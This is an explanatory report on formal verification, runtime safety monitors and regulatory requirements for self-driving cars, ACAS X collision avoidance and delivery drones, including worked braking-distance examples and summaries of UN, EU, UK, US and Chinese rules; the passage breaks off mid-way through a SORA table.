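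Szász and colleagues deliberately built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but differently on particular computers, and every verification tool they tested gave wrong results for them. In an ordinary network, rounding differences are usually tiny and matter mainly when two decisions have almost equal scores. A developer who wants certification credit must still address them, because DO-333 already requires aircraft software developers to justify their assumptions about rounding. One option is to run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where engineers can put a firm limit on the rounding error.

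Verification tools also contain ordinary bugs. The VNN-COMP organisers marked at least one answer wrong from eight of the 13 tools, including one from the winner. Of the 1,135 wrong answers, 955 came from an unfinished tool in which a late bug corrupted the counterexamples. A false proof is more dangerous than a false counterexample and much harder to detect, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

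The organisers deduct 15 times as many points for a wrong answer as they award for a correct one, and one problem set contains counterexamples hidden where standard searches tend to miss them. In 2026 they also tightened the rules on rounding. Previously, if one tool proved a property and another offered a counterexample very slightly outside the permitted range, both could count as correct. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want every tool to produce a proof that others can check. A certifier would then need to trust only the checker, which could be a much simpler program.

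### What the international standard asks for

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023, explains how to choose, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It is voluntary unless a regulator or contract makes it binding.

An assessor who follows the standard has to state the property to be proved and its domain, the set of inputs over which it should hold. The standard describes four kinds of property. Stability means that the decision stays the same across the domain, as in local robustness. Sensitivity is how much the output varies, and relevance is how much each input contributes to the output. Reachability covers which situations can arise when a network acts repeatedly in its environment, for example whether a drone that follows the network's advice can come too close to another aircraft.

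A regulator that adopted the standard would still have to decide which properties matter and how large the domain must be. Otherwise, a manufacturer could present a valid proof about pixel changes of one step in 255, and the regulator would learn little about how the car behaves in fog.

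## Proving a simple monitor instead of the neural network

A designer who cannot prove enough about a neural network can use a small, verified program to override it, an approach called runtime assurance. A complex controller, which may contain a neural network, computes each proposed action. A monitor then checks whether the vehicle could still reach a safe state after that action. If not, a simple fallback controller takes over, for example by braking. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design in 2001 under the name Simplex.

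### A robot approaching a kerb

Suppose a delivery robot travels at up to 2 metres per second and its fallback is to brake at 1 m/s². From top speed it needs 2 metres to stop. The monitor measures the distance to the kerb ten times a second, so the robot can cover 0.2 metres between measurements. The monitor has to switch to the fallback at 2.2 metres, because if it waited until 2 metres, the robot could be 1.8 metres from the kerb when the next measurement arrived.

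To prove that this works, engineers define a set of safe states. For the robot, these are all the combinations of position and speed from which braking stops it short of the kerb. The engineers then prove that the fallback always keeps the robot inside the set, and that the monitor never approves an action that could take the robot outside it before the next check. A robot that starts in the set will therefore stay there, whatever the network outputs.

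The proof depends on assumptions about sensors and timing. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the robot travels another 0.6 metres. If the distance sensor can also be wrong by 0.1 metres, the switching distance must grow from 2.2 to 2.9 metres to allow for both. A longer switching distance does not help if the sensor misses the kerb altogether.

The proof makes no assumptions about the neural network, so developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. This is a big advantage for software that changes several times a year. But a monitor that only keeps the robot off the road does not protect pedestrians on the pavement.

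The standards body ASTM International covers this design in a standard practice called F3269. The first version, from 2017, was for unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general. It describes how to surround a complex function with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. The developer must show that these parts are trustworthy, and can then use a complex function that would not pass the same scrutiny. F3269 does not require formal proof. It is voluntary, but an aviation authority can accept it as a way to meet its rules for drones.

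### How far to stay behind another car

Intel's subsidiary Mobileye proposed a way to prove that a self-driving car was not to blame for a crash. Its engineers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out the rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They point out that no car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in by others cannot stop them from hitting it. RSS instead aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by other drivers.

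One RSS rule sets the minimum gap to the car ahead. It assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes gently. The formula, as set out in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*.

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *ρ* is its response time, *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time, and *b* is the minimum braking it then applies. The car ahead has speed *u* and brakes at no more than *B*.

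Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². The car behind travels 15.25 metres and reaches 31 m/s before it brakes, then travels another 120.1 metres while braking. The car ahead stops in 56.25 metres. The gap must therefore be about 79.1 metres.

The table shows what happens if the car keeps this gap but one of the braking assumptions is wrong.

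| What actually happens | Gap needed | Speed at impact with a 79-metre gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 79 m | No impact |
| The car behind brakes at only 3 m/s² | 119 m | 56 km/h |
| The car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² | 90 m | 34 km/h |
| The car ahead hits something and stops dead | 135 m | 76 km/h |

A wet road could easily cause the failure in the second row. More cautious assumptions would prevent it, but they would also lengthen the required gap. At 79 metres, the gap is already 2.6 seconds, and in heavy traffic other drivers would move into it. If the developer makes the more optimistic assumption that the car behind will also brake at 8 m/s², the required gap falls to 19 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want RSS to allow agile driving, and say that developers should settle the values with regulators.

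*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a formal verification of the RSS model, including proofs for two cars in the same lane travelling in the same direction or towards each other. Cars travelling towards each other both have to stop, so with the values above they must start braking when they are at least 271 metres apart. The proofs show that the distances are sufficient under the stated assumptions, but they cannot show that a particular car on a particular road will brake at 4 m/s².

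### Checking the advice of ACAS X

ACAS X is the FAA's collision-avoidance system for airliners, related to the drone system whose neural networks Katz and colleagues checked. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It advises pilots to climb, to descend, not to climb or not to descend. The advice comes from a table of scores that a computer calculated by weighing the likely movements of two aircraft.

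The table was too large to verify directly, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked out where the other aircraft could be for each piece of advice to be safe. For "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", they traced the path of a pilot who complies as weakly as the rules allow, and drew the collision zone around every point on it. An aircraft below all these zones is safe, because a pilot who climbs harder only moves further away from it. The team used a theorem prover to check that advice given within these safe regions never leads to a near collision.

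They then compared the regions with the advice at all 648,591,384,375 points in the table. Assuming pilots take three seconds to react, 97.7% of the points either had safe advice or had no safe advice available. The other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, were counterexamples, where the table's advice was not provably safe but different advice would have been.

In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while another, 1,200 feet above it, descends towards it at the same rate. If neither pilot reacted, the aircraft would pass with about 1,000 feet of vertical separation. The table advises "do not climb". If the climbing pilot obeys at once and levels off, the aircraft pass only 67 feet apart about 20 seconds later. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers then worked to improve. They had independently discovered similar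 behaviour in simulations, so proof was not the only way to find such problems.

Most of the counterexamples were less serious. The 2015 analysis treated advice as unsafe unless the pilot could follow it forever, but ACAS X can change its advice every second. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues allowed for a later correction in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016). This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on how quickly and sharply they assumed the pilot would react. They turned these cases into test encounters for the developers. *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, by Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, describes a verified safety condition used to evaluate the final version of ACAS X independently.

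The early proofs assumed that both aircraft's positions and speeds are known exactly and that the other aircraft flies in a straight line. The comparison also did not cover situations between the table's points, where ACAS X combines the scores of neighbouring points. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removed the straight-line assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may make the worst possible move. The proof still has to limit how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft.

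The original proof needed hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a way to derive the safe regions automatically.

Jeannin and colleagues used the safe regions to check the table on the ground, but they also proposed an in-flight monitor that would use them to replace any advice outside its safe region. The monitor would need a formula it can evaluate quickly. The most natural definition of a safe region refers to every future moment, which makes it easy to understand but slow to check. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) explains that an equivalent formula that divides the space into cases is fast enough for a real controller.

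### Storing a network's mistakes

The safety nets in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* pair neural networks with a list of exceptions that corrects their mistakes. They exploit the fact that the problem is small enough to check completely. Developers at the German Aerospace Center built one safety net for turning advice and another for advice to climb or descend.

| | Turning advice | Climb and descent advice |
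|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Average time per answer | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

A version of ACAS X that used only a table would need at least 4 GiB of memory. The paper's example of a current flight computer has 512 MB, which is enough for either safety net. Both are also easily fast enough for ACAS X, which updates its advice about once a second, although the developers measured their speed on a powerful workstation. A less accurate network would need a longer list of exceptions, but the combined system would still match the table at every point.

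The real systems are much larger. The developers estimate that each part of the full drone system would have about 1.2 billion points, compared with 53,792 in theirs. The guarantee does not apply between points, where their system uses the advice for the nearest one. A safety net that matches the table perfectly can still be unsafe, because it will reproduce any mistake in the table, such as advising "do not climb" when the pilot should keep climbing.

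### Checking a certificate during the journey

A neural certificate is a network that helps prove that a controller is safe. It gives every state of the system a score, which must be zero or higher wherever the system can start and negative in every unsafe state. If the controller never lets the score fall below zero, the system cannot reach an unsafe state. Someone still has to prove that the certificate meets these conditions. For a certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons, a conventional tool had not finished the proof after two hours.

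The monitor designed by Henzinger and colleagues checks only the states that the system could reach soon. If the monitor takes a reading every *ε* seconds and the fallback needs *h* seconds to work, each check must finish within *ε* seconds and cover at least the next *h* + 2*ε* seconds. The extra 2*ε* seconds cover the calculation and the wait for the next result. If a vehicle needs 8 seconds to stop and its monitor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, the monitor must check at least 8.2 seconds ahead.

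In the team's simulated satellite docking, checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well within the 100 available, even when the monitor looked 20 seconds ahead. This is encouraging, but the guarantee requires every check to finish on time, and a low average doesn't ensure that. Checks can take longer near the edge of the certified region, where they matter most, and the team acknowledges that a fallback triggered there may act too late.

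The monitor, using the certificate that the conventional tool could not settle, raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead, but in 164 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite might go, so some of these runs might have ended safely without intervention.

### When the monitor cannot see

A car whose monitor applies the RSS rule perfectly can still crash if its perception system misses the car ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent sensing systems. If each one misses a dangerous object once in about 32,000 hours, and the misses are independent, both will miss one in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Checking each system separately would take roughly 100,000 hours of driving data, which is feasible. But Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written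 programs showed that assuming independence is risky, and heavy fog can impair a camera and a laser scanner together.

Another answer is to give the monitor a simpler perception system of its own. Perception Simplex, which Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues describe in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), uses a laser scanner and a geometric algorithm without machine learning. Engineers can prove that it will detect any obstacle taller than a minimum height, which increases with distance. It only has to detect that something is there, not recognise it as a pedestrian.

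The detection range then limits the car's speed. Suppose the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle within 40 metres, and the car responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s². At 16 m/s (58 km/h), the car travels 8 metres before it brakes and 32 metres while braking, so it can just stop in time. At 30 m/s, it would need 127.5 metres to stop.

The guarantee assumes that the scanner works and that obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car. It does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road or a vehicle that crosses the car's path.

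### When the monitor brakes too often

Perception Simplex cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it may stop the car for something the car would have driven past. Bansal, Sha and colleagues designed Synergistic Simplex to reduce these interventions by letting the monitor use the neural network's estimate of the lane markings. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores anything beyond that. The monitor can also report to the planning software which limit its plan would break, so the software can look for a safe alternative before the fallback takes over.

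The team simulated a network that fails to detect an obstacle, with ten runs for each design and position.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With the obstacle in its lane, the car completed no routes under either Simplex design because each run ended when the car stopped. In a separate simulation where the planning software could use the monitor's feedback, the car completed 29 of 39 routes. These tests were small and used stationary obstacles, but they show that a monitor can become much less cautious without causing collisions.

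The design allows unverified information into the part of the system that is supposed to be verified. Bansal and colleagues say that safety standards prohibit this, so a developer would have to persuade a certifier to make an exception. They argue for one by proving that the original guarantee survives if lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, meaning that neither affects the other. But in their test the same neural network produced both from the same sensor data, so a single cause, such as glare, could make both fail.

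The guarantee does not cover the case where both functions have failed, and Synergistic Simplex can then be more dangerous than Perception Simplex. If each fault has a 50% chance of passing through each link to the next part of the system, the team's formulas give a 50% chance of a dangerous outcome with Perception Simplex, 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 75% with the network alone.

### When there is no safe action

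A monitor can guarantee safety only if a safe action exists. Jeannin and colleagues found that at 11 to 14 billion points in the ACAS X table, about 2% of the total, no available advice was provably safe, even with a later correction. For example, two aircraft flying head-on at the same height may already be too close to avoid a collision. Designers try to prevent this by triggering the fallback while a safe action still exists, which is why the proof requires the vehicle to start in a safe state.

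Other road users can still leave the automated car without a safe option. If a driver cuts in 20 metres ahead at motorway speed, the gap is far below the RSS minimum. RSS requires the automated car to brake until the gap is safe again, and assigns responsibility for any crash to whoever broke the rules. The passengers are still in danger if the driver ahead brakes hard before then.

Stopping can also create danger. Perception Simplex has only one fallback, a full stop, and the system's proof covers collisions with obstacles ahead, not with a lorry approaching from behind. On a motorway, pulling over to the hard shoulder would usually be safer, but the car would have to find the shoulder, check for traffic and steer across lanes. A fallback that does all this is much harder to verify than one that only brakes.

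A drone has a similar problem, because it needs somewhere to land. Its operator can plan routes that keep a suitable landing site within reach, such as the rooftops in Bakirtzis and colleagues' example. This gives engineers a fallback they can analyse, but the drone can fly only where such sites exist, and the proof must assume they stay clear.

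## What regulators of road vehicles ask for

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (ADS). An ADS is the hardware and software that do all the driving within stated conditions (the "operational design domain"), such as motorways in daylight. The rules cover cars that need no driver and cars that sometimes hand control back to one. Manufacturers must make a documented case that the system is safe, which they support mainly with tests, audits and monitoring in service.

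The forum wrote two versions because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation 185 is for places with type approval, such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea, and countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the second version is a template with no legal force until a country puts it into its own law. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) expects members of the group to start that process. But a country that decides it cannot adopt the text only has to tell the forum why, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

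Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* instead reported that the rules would take effect in about a month.

### What a manufacturer submits

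A manufacturer first needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for identifying hazards, approving design changes and responding to problems on the road. Auditors examine these procedures, not the car.

The manufacturer must also test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on public roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary from a website that tracks vehicle rules. A simulator may leave out hazards found on real roads, so the manufacturer must show that its simulation tools are credible. A June 2026 amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs would also require the manufacturer to document what each set of tools can simulate and where the tools fall short.

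The test results support a safety case, which must show that the ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The rules leave manufacturers to work out what that means in practice. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let them compare the ADS with data on real drivers, with what a careful driver would do, or with both. The proposal does not presume either approach is better. The choice matters for formal proof because crash data lead to a statistical claim, while a precise description of careful driving could serve as a specification.

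The authority or its assessor reviews the safety case and can run its own tests. Under draft guidance from spring 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the assessor may choose scenarios from the manufacturer's own safety claims and test the car inside, at the edge of or outside its operational design domain. If the ADS is in a collision during testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause and, if the ADS contributed, show before approval that it has dealt with the problem. The test laboratory does not need formal accreditation.

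After approval, the manufacturer monitors its cars and reports serious safety events. Regulators want to spot danger before people are hurt, so the European Commission has studied possible warning signs in 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best measure was the distance to the vehicle ahead, which scored 0.883, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). This score means that the measure ranks a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

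None of the summaries from UN News, NHTSA and GlobalAutoRegs mentions formal proof. A short summary could easily omit a clause that accepts proof as one kind of evidence, but would be less likely to omit a requirement for proof. UN News quotes the forum's parent body as asking for "robust design, validation and compliance with traffic rules", which manufacturers are to demonstrate through simulation, track tests and road trials.

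The guidance might still include more about proof. The latest draft, dated 13 November 2026, covers the structure of a safety case and the evidence for each requirement. The forum could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The guidance is meant to explain the rules without adding obligations, so it could encourage proof but not require it.

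### Fewer fixed criteria

In March 2026, the co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the draft sets no single performance metric.

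An older UN rule shows what a strict criterion looks like. Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. When a slower car cuts in, the automated car must avoid hitting it if the time to collision is longer than

*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows the automated car 0.35 seconds to respond and then assumes it brakes at 6 m/s². If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The rule applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

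Engineers could use this formula as a specification and try to prove that the planning software always brakes in time, assuming the sensors measure the other car correctly.

The more flexible rules of 2026 make it easier for a manufacturer to offer a proof, since it can choose any property that helps its safety case. They also make it harder for an authority to demand one, because the property must first be stated precisely, and the new rules leave more of that work to the manufacturer.

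Some basic definitions remain unsettled. In May 2026 a group called Sentient Futures proposed that the term "other road user" should include animals. Some of the experts at the meeting asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the question was put off. Although a human assessor can apply a vague definition sensibly, a proof tool requires one that specifies exactly which animals count.

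### A proof inside a safety case

A manufacturer might claim that its driverless shuttle, which travels at up to 8 m/s (29 km/h), will not hit a stationary object in its lane. The manufacturer would argue that the shuttle can always stop in time if four supporting claims are true.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The scanner detects every object taller than 30 cm from at least 20 metres away | Track tests, including in rain and low sun |
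| The shuttle starts braking within 0.5 seconds of an order to brake | Timing measurements on the real vehicle |
| The brakes slow the shuttle by at least 4 m/s² | Brake tests on wet and dry roads |
| The software orders full braking before the object is too close for the shuttle to stop | Computer-checked proof about the code |

At top speed the shuttle travels 4 metres before it starts braking and 8 metres while braking. The software therefore has to order braking while the object is at least 12 metres away, well within the scanner's range. The proof covers every speed and distance in the specification and could replace many tests of the braking software.

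The rest of the case depends on measurements. If wet leaves halve the braking to 2 m/s², and the software brakes at the last moment that would be safe under its original braking assumption, the shuttle will hit the object at about 20 km/h, even though the proof is correct. The assessor then mainly has to judge whether the brake tests covered the worst roads on the route.

*Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) presents a way to judge separately how well the evidence supports each claim. In this example, the claim about the software would be well supported, but the claim about the brakes might not be. This helps to prevent assessors from overlooking weak evidence for one claim because the evidence for another is impressive.

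### What the voluntary standards add

Manufacturers can draw on several published standards when building a safety case. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic safety in cars, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. It grades hazards from A to D according to how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how easily somebody could control it. In a driverless car, nobody on board can take control, which tends to push the grade towards D.

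The 2018 edition grades methods for checking individual software units as follows.

| Method | Levels A and B | Levels C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | No recommendation for or against | Recommended |
| Semi-formal verification | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Static analysis by abstract interpretation | Recommended | Recommended |
| Other static code analysis | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
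| Tests based on the requirements | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

Developers must choose a suitable combination of methods and should prefer those with the higher grade. They can therefore comply with the standard at level D, the strictest, without formal verification. The railway standard EN 50716 endorses formal verification more strongly, as it highly recommends formal proof of software components at its top two levels.

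The table in ISO 26262 lists abstract interpretation, the method behind Airbus's tool Astrée, in a separate row, although it too can supply a proof. The standard therefore recommends one limited form of proof at every level.

A car can also be dangerous when nothing has broken. For example, a working camera may fail to see a white lorry against a bright sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise because the design is not good enough for the situation. Developers look for scenarios in which the car would behave dangerously, change the design or restrict its use, and then gather evidence that few dangerous scenarios remain undiscovered.

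ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to machine learning, including whether the training data represent the conditions in which the car will drive. UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020, sets out what the safety case for an autonomous product should address but leaves the choice of technology and methods to the developer.

*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes ISO 21448 and UL 4600 as frameworks for coverage analysis. Coverage here means how much of the driving environment the tests represent, not how much of the code they run. One proposal for the UN guidance suggests assessing coverage by environment, driving skill, type of scenario and traffic rule, and states that none of these is enough by itself.

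All four standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Manufacturers may still find them hard to ignore, since an assessor who knows ISO 26262 will probably ask about any departure from it.

### Four legal systems

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It requires the manufacturer to have a safety management system and to document that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The original text gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible target, though manufacturers may justify another. Using driving alone to show that a system meets this target would take about 30 million hours without a death, so in practice the manufacturer also needs other evidence. That evidence may include formal proof, but the regulation does not require it.

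Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it does not mention formal proof. It uses "robustness" to mean resilience against errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backup systems as one way to achieve it. The article also does not apply directly to AI that serves as a safety component in type-approved vehicles. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules, so a demand for proof would have to come through vehicle law.

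Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate authorisation for self-driving cars. Ministers must set safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and it commits an offence if it gives false safety information or withholds information it should disclose. The Act does not mention formal proof and leaves most questions about evidence to later regulations. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

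The United States has no equivalent approval. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and in May 2026 no federal safety rule specifically for ADS was in force, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls, and it requires companies to report certain crashes. In July 2026 it began to update its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, the driving skills an ADS should have, and advanced testing methods. The public can comment until July 2027.

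States fill part of the gap. A 2025 Texas law requires authorisation for driverless commercial vehicles, but the state relies largely on the company's own statement that its vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails. California requires permits for testing and for deployment, and can suspend them.

In 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, declaring the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. A proof that the software always pulls over after a side impact would not have prevented the dragging, because the error was in how the software classified the crash.

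China is writing mandatory standards for cars that drive themselves but may need a driver to take over (Level 3) and cars that need no driver within their operating conditions (Level 4). In June 2026 its industry ministry said the standards would build on the global regulation and add more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The ministry also wants stronger rules on training and informing users. More detailed requirements could give engineers clearer specifications against which to prove their software correct, although the ministry's announcement did not mention proof.

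### Who gets to see the evidence

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has approved Tesla's driver-assistance system, which can steer, brake and accelerate while the driver supervises. Because it needs this supervision, the system is not an ADS, and the United Nations regulation on driver control assistance systems leaves responsibility with the driver. Critics object that the safety data behind the approval are not public. Their objection raises the question of whether anyone besides the manufacturer and one authority should be able to check the evidence, and that question will matter even more for cars without drivers.

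Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of the data confidential, such as protecting source code and the privacy of people the cars' cameras record. But outside researchers who cannot see the data cannot tell whether the authority asked the right questions. They cannot check, for example, whether the manufacturer compared its cars on motorways with human drivers on all roads, which would make the cars look safer than they are.

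Mutual recognition widens the problem. When Switzerland asked about authorities' powers under one paragraph of the draft UN regulation, Britain's representative replied that the paragraph applied only to the authority granting an approval, not to those receiving it. A country could therefore have to accept a car based on another country's review, without the same power to examine the evidence.

Even the approving authority may see only a summary. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), by the British engineering company HORIBA MIRA, envisaged that manufacturers of low-speed automated vehicles would give the regulator safety case reports and keep the full safety cases themselves, because the full versions might be impractical to scrutinise. This would save time, but the manufacturer would decide what the reports left out.

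Sharing evidence is even harder when a supplier makes the ADS and another company builds the car. British officials have considered whether an authority could approve the ADS separately, so that it would not have to repeat the assessment for every vehicle. In an October 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), they warn that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could be unclear.

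With a formal proof, a manufacturer could publish the specification and assumptions without revealing its source code, and outside engineers could then object to an unrealistic braking figure or a missing hazard. The authority could run the proof checker itself. But a proof would not settle a dispute about how often a system makes mistakes on real roads, because only data from those roads can do that.

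### Can a manufacturer argue its way to approval?

Flexible safety cases have advantages over fixed tests. A city shuttle and a motorway lorry face different hazards, and a test that suits one may be useless for the other. Companies can also design for a known test, as Volkswagen did with diesel car software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. A safety case also lets a developer present new kinds of evidence, including proof, without waiting for an authority to rewrite its rules.

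The main criticism is that the manufacturer chooses the claims, the argument and most of the evidence. Nancy Leveson, of the Knight and Leveson experiment, has warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She wants them to look for ways it could be dangerous.

A safety case can miss a fatal danger. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. They had left open about 40% of the hazards they identified. The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, which did not prevent these failures.

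The 2026 UN rules partly protect against a weak argument, because authorities audit the company, can run their own tests and receive reports after approval. But a British paper from September 2026 found requirements in Regulation 185 that no assessment provision covers, as well as assessment provisions that don't correspond to any requirement. *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, in the German trade magazine Autohaus, calls the rules' demands on driving ability modest.

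The flexible approach seems reasonable for a technology that is still changing, as long as assessors have the expertise and access to challenge the manufacturer. Fixed minimum criteria would make it stronger. An authority could accept a broad safety case and still require proof that the planning software satisfies a few precise properties, such as the cut-in formula in Regulation 157.

The next phase of the UN work could move away from technical requirements for AI or add special requirements for some systems. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would regulate AI through company processes instead of technical requirements, and would avoid the need to re-approve updated models. Japan raised concerns about end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing the manoeuvre, because investigators may be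 unable to reproduce such a system's decisions or find the cause of a crash. It wants the group to consider special requirements for these systems. A pure end-to-end system has no separate planning software to verify, so engineers would need to add something like the simple monitors used in runtime assurance before they could offer a proof of this kind.

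## What aviation authorities ask for from drones and learned software

Aviation authorities do not require formal proof for drones or for learned software. A European authority may accept a declaration for the design of a small delivery drone, and the United States plans to do the same. EASA is exploring proof as one kind of acceptable evidence for neural networks in aircraft. EASA and the FAA are starting with functions whose failure would do limited harm.

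### How SORA grades a delivery flight

The European Union divides drone flights into three categories. Low-risk flights, such as filming with a small drone that the pilot can see, need no authorisation. The riskiest, such as carrying passengers, need certification much like an airliner's. Most deliveries fall in between and need authorisation from a national authority. Operators usually apply for it using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, a group of experts from national aviation authorities.

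SORA scores the danger to people on the ground and the danger to other aircraft. Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre, using a drone 1.5 metres across with a top speed of 30 m/s. Under SORA 2.5, the 2024 version, the assessment might go as follows.

| Step | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Initial ground risk | Drone under 3 metres across, fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre | 6 |
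| Credit for shelter | Most people below are indoors | −1 |
| Credit for a parachute | The drone hits the ground more slowly | −1 |
| Final ground risk | | 4 |
| Air risk | Low flight over a built-up area, outside controlled airspace | Class c, on a scale from a to d |
| Assurance level | Ground risk 4 combined with air risk c | IV, on a scale from I to VI |

Each point of ground risk is roughly a tenfold change in danger. If the company can also show that its route has far fewer other aircraft than SORA assumes, the air risk may drop to class b and the assurance level to III.

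SORA grades each safety measure by its "robustness", which combines integrity (how much safety the measure adds) with assurance (how good the evidence is). This meaning is unrelated to how software handles unusual inputs. At low assurance, the company declares that the measure works. Medium assurance needs supporting evidence, such as test results, and high assurance needs a competent third party to accept the claim. A measure's robustness is the lower of its integrity and assurance levels, so an excellent parachute backed only by a declaration has low robustness. SORA gives no credit for a parachute with low robustness, so the company in this example needs test data for its parachute, though it can declare that people are sheltered.

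The assurance level then determines how robustly the company must meet 17 safety objectives. One of them is that the drone's design, including its software, takes account of safety and reliability. The table shows what this objective requires at every level except the lowest. It also shows the failure rate SORA associates with each level, and how much failure-free flying is needed to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, using the 3/*p* rule.

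| Assurance level | Acceptable rate of losing control | Failure-free hours needed | Robustness required of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 1 in 100 hours | 300 | None |
| III | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | Low |
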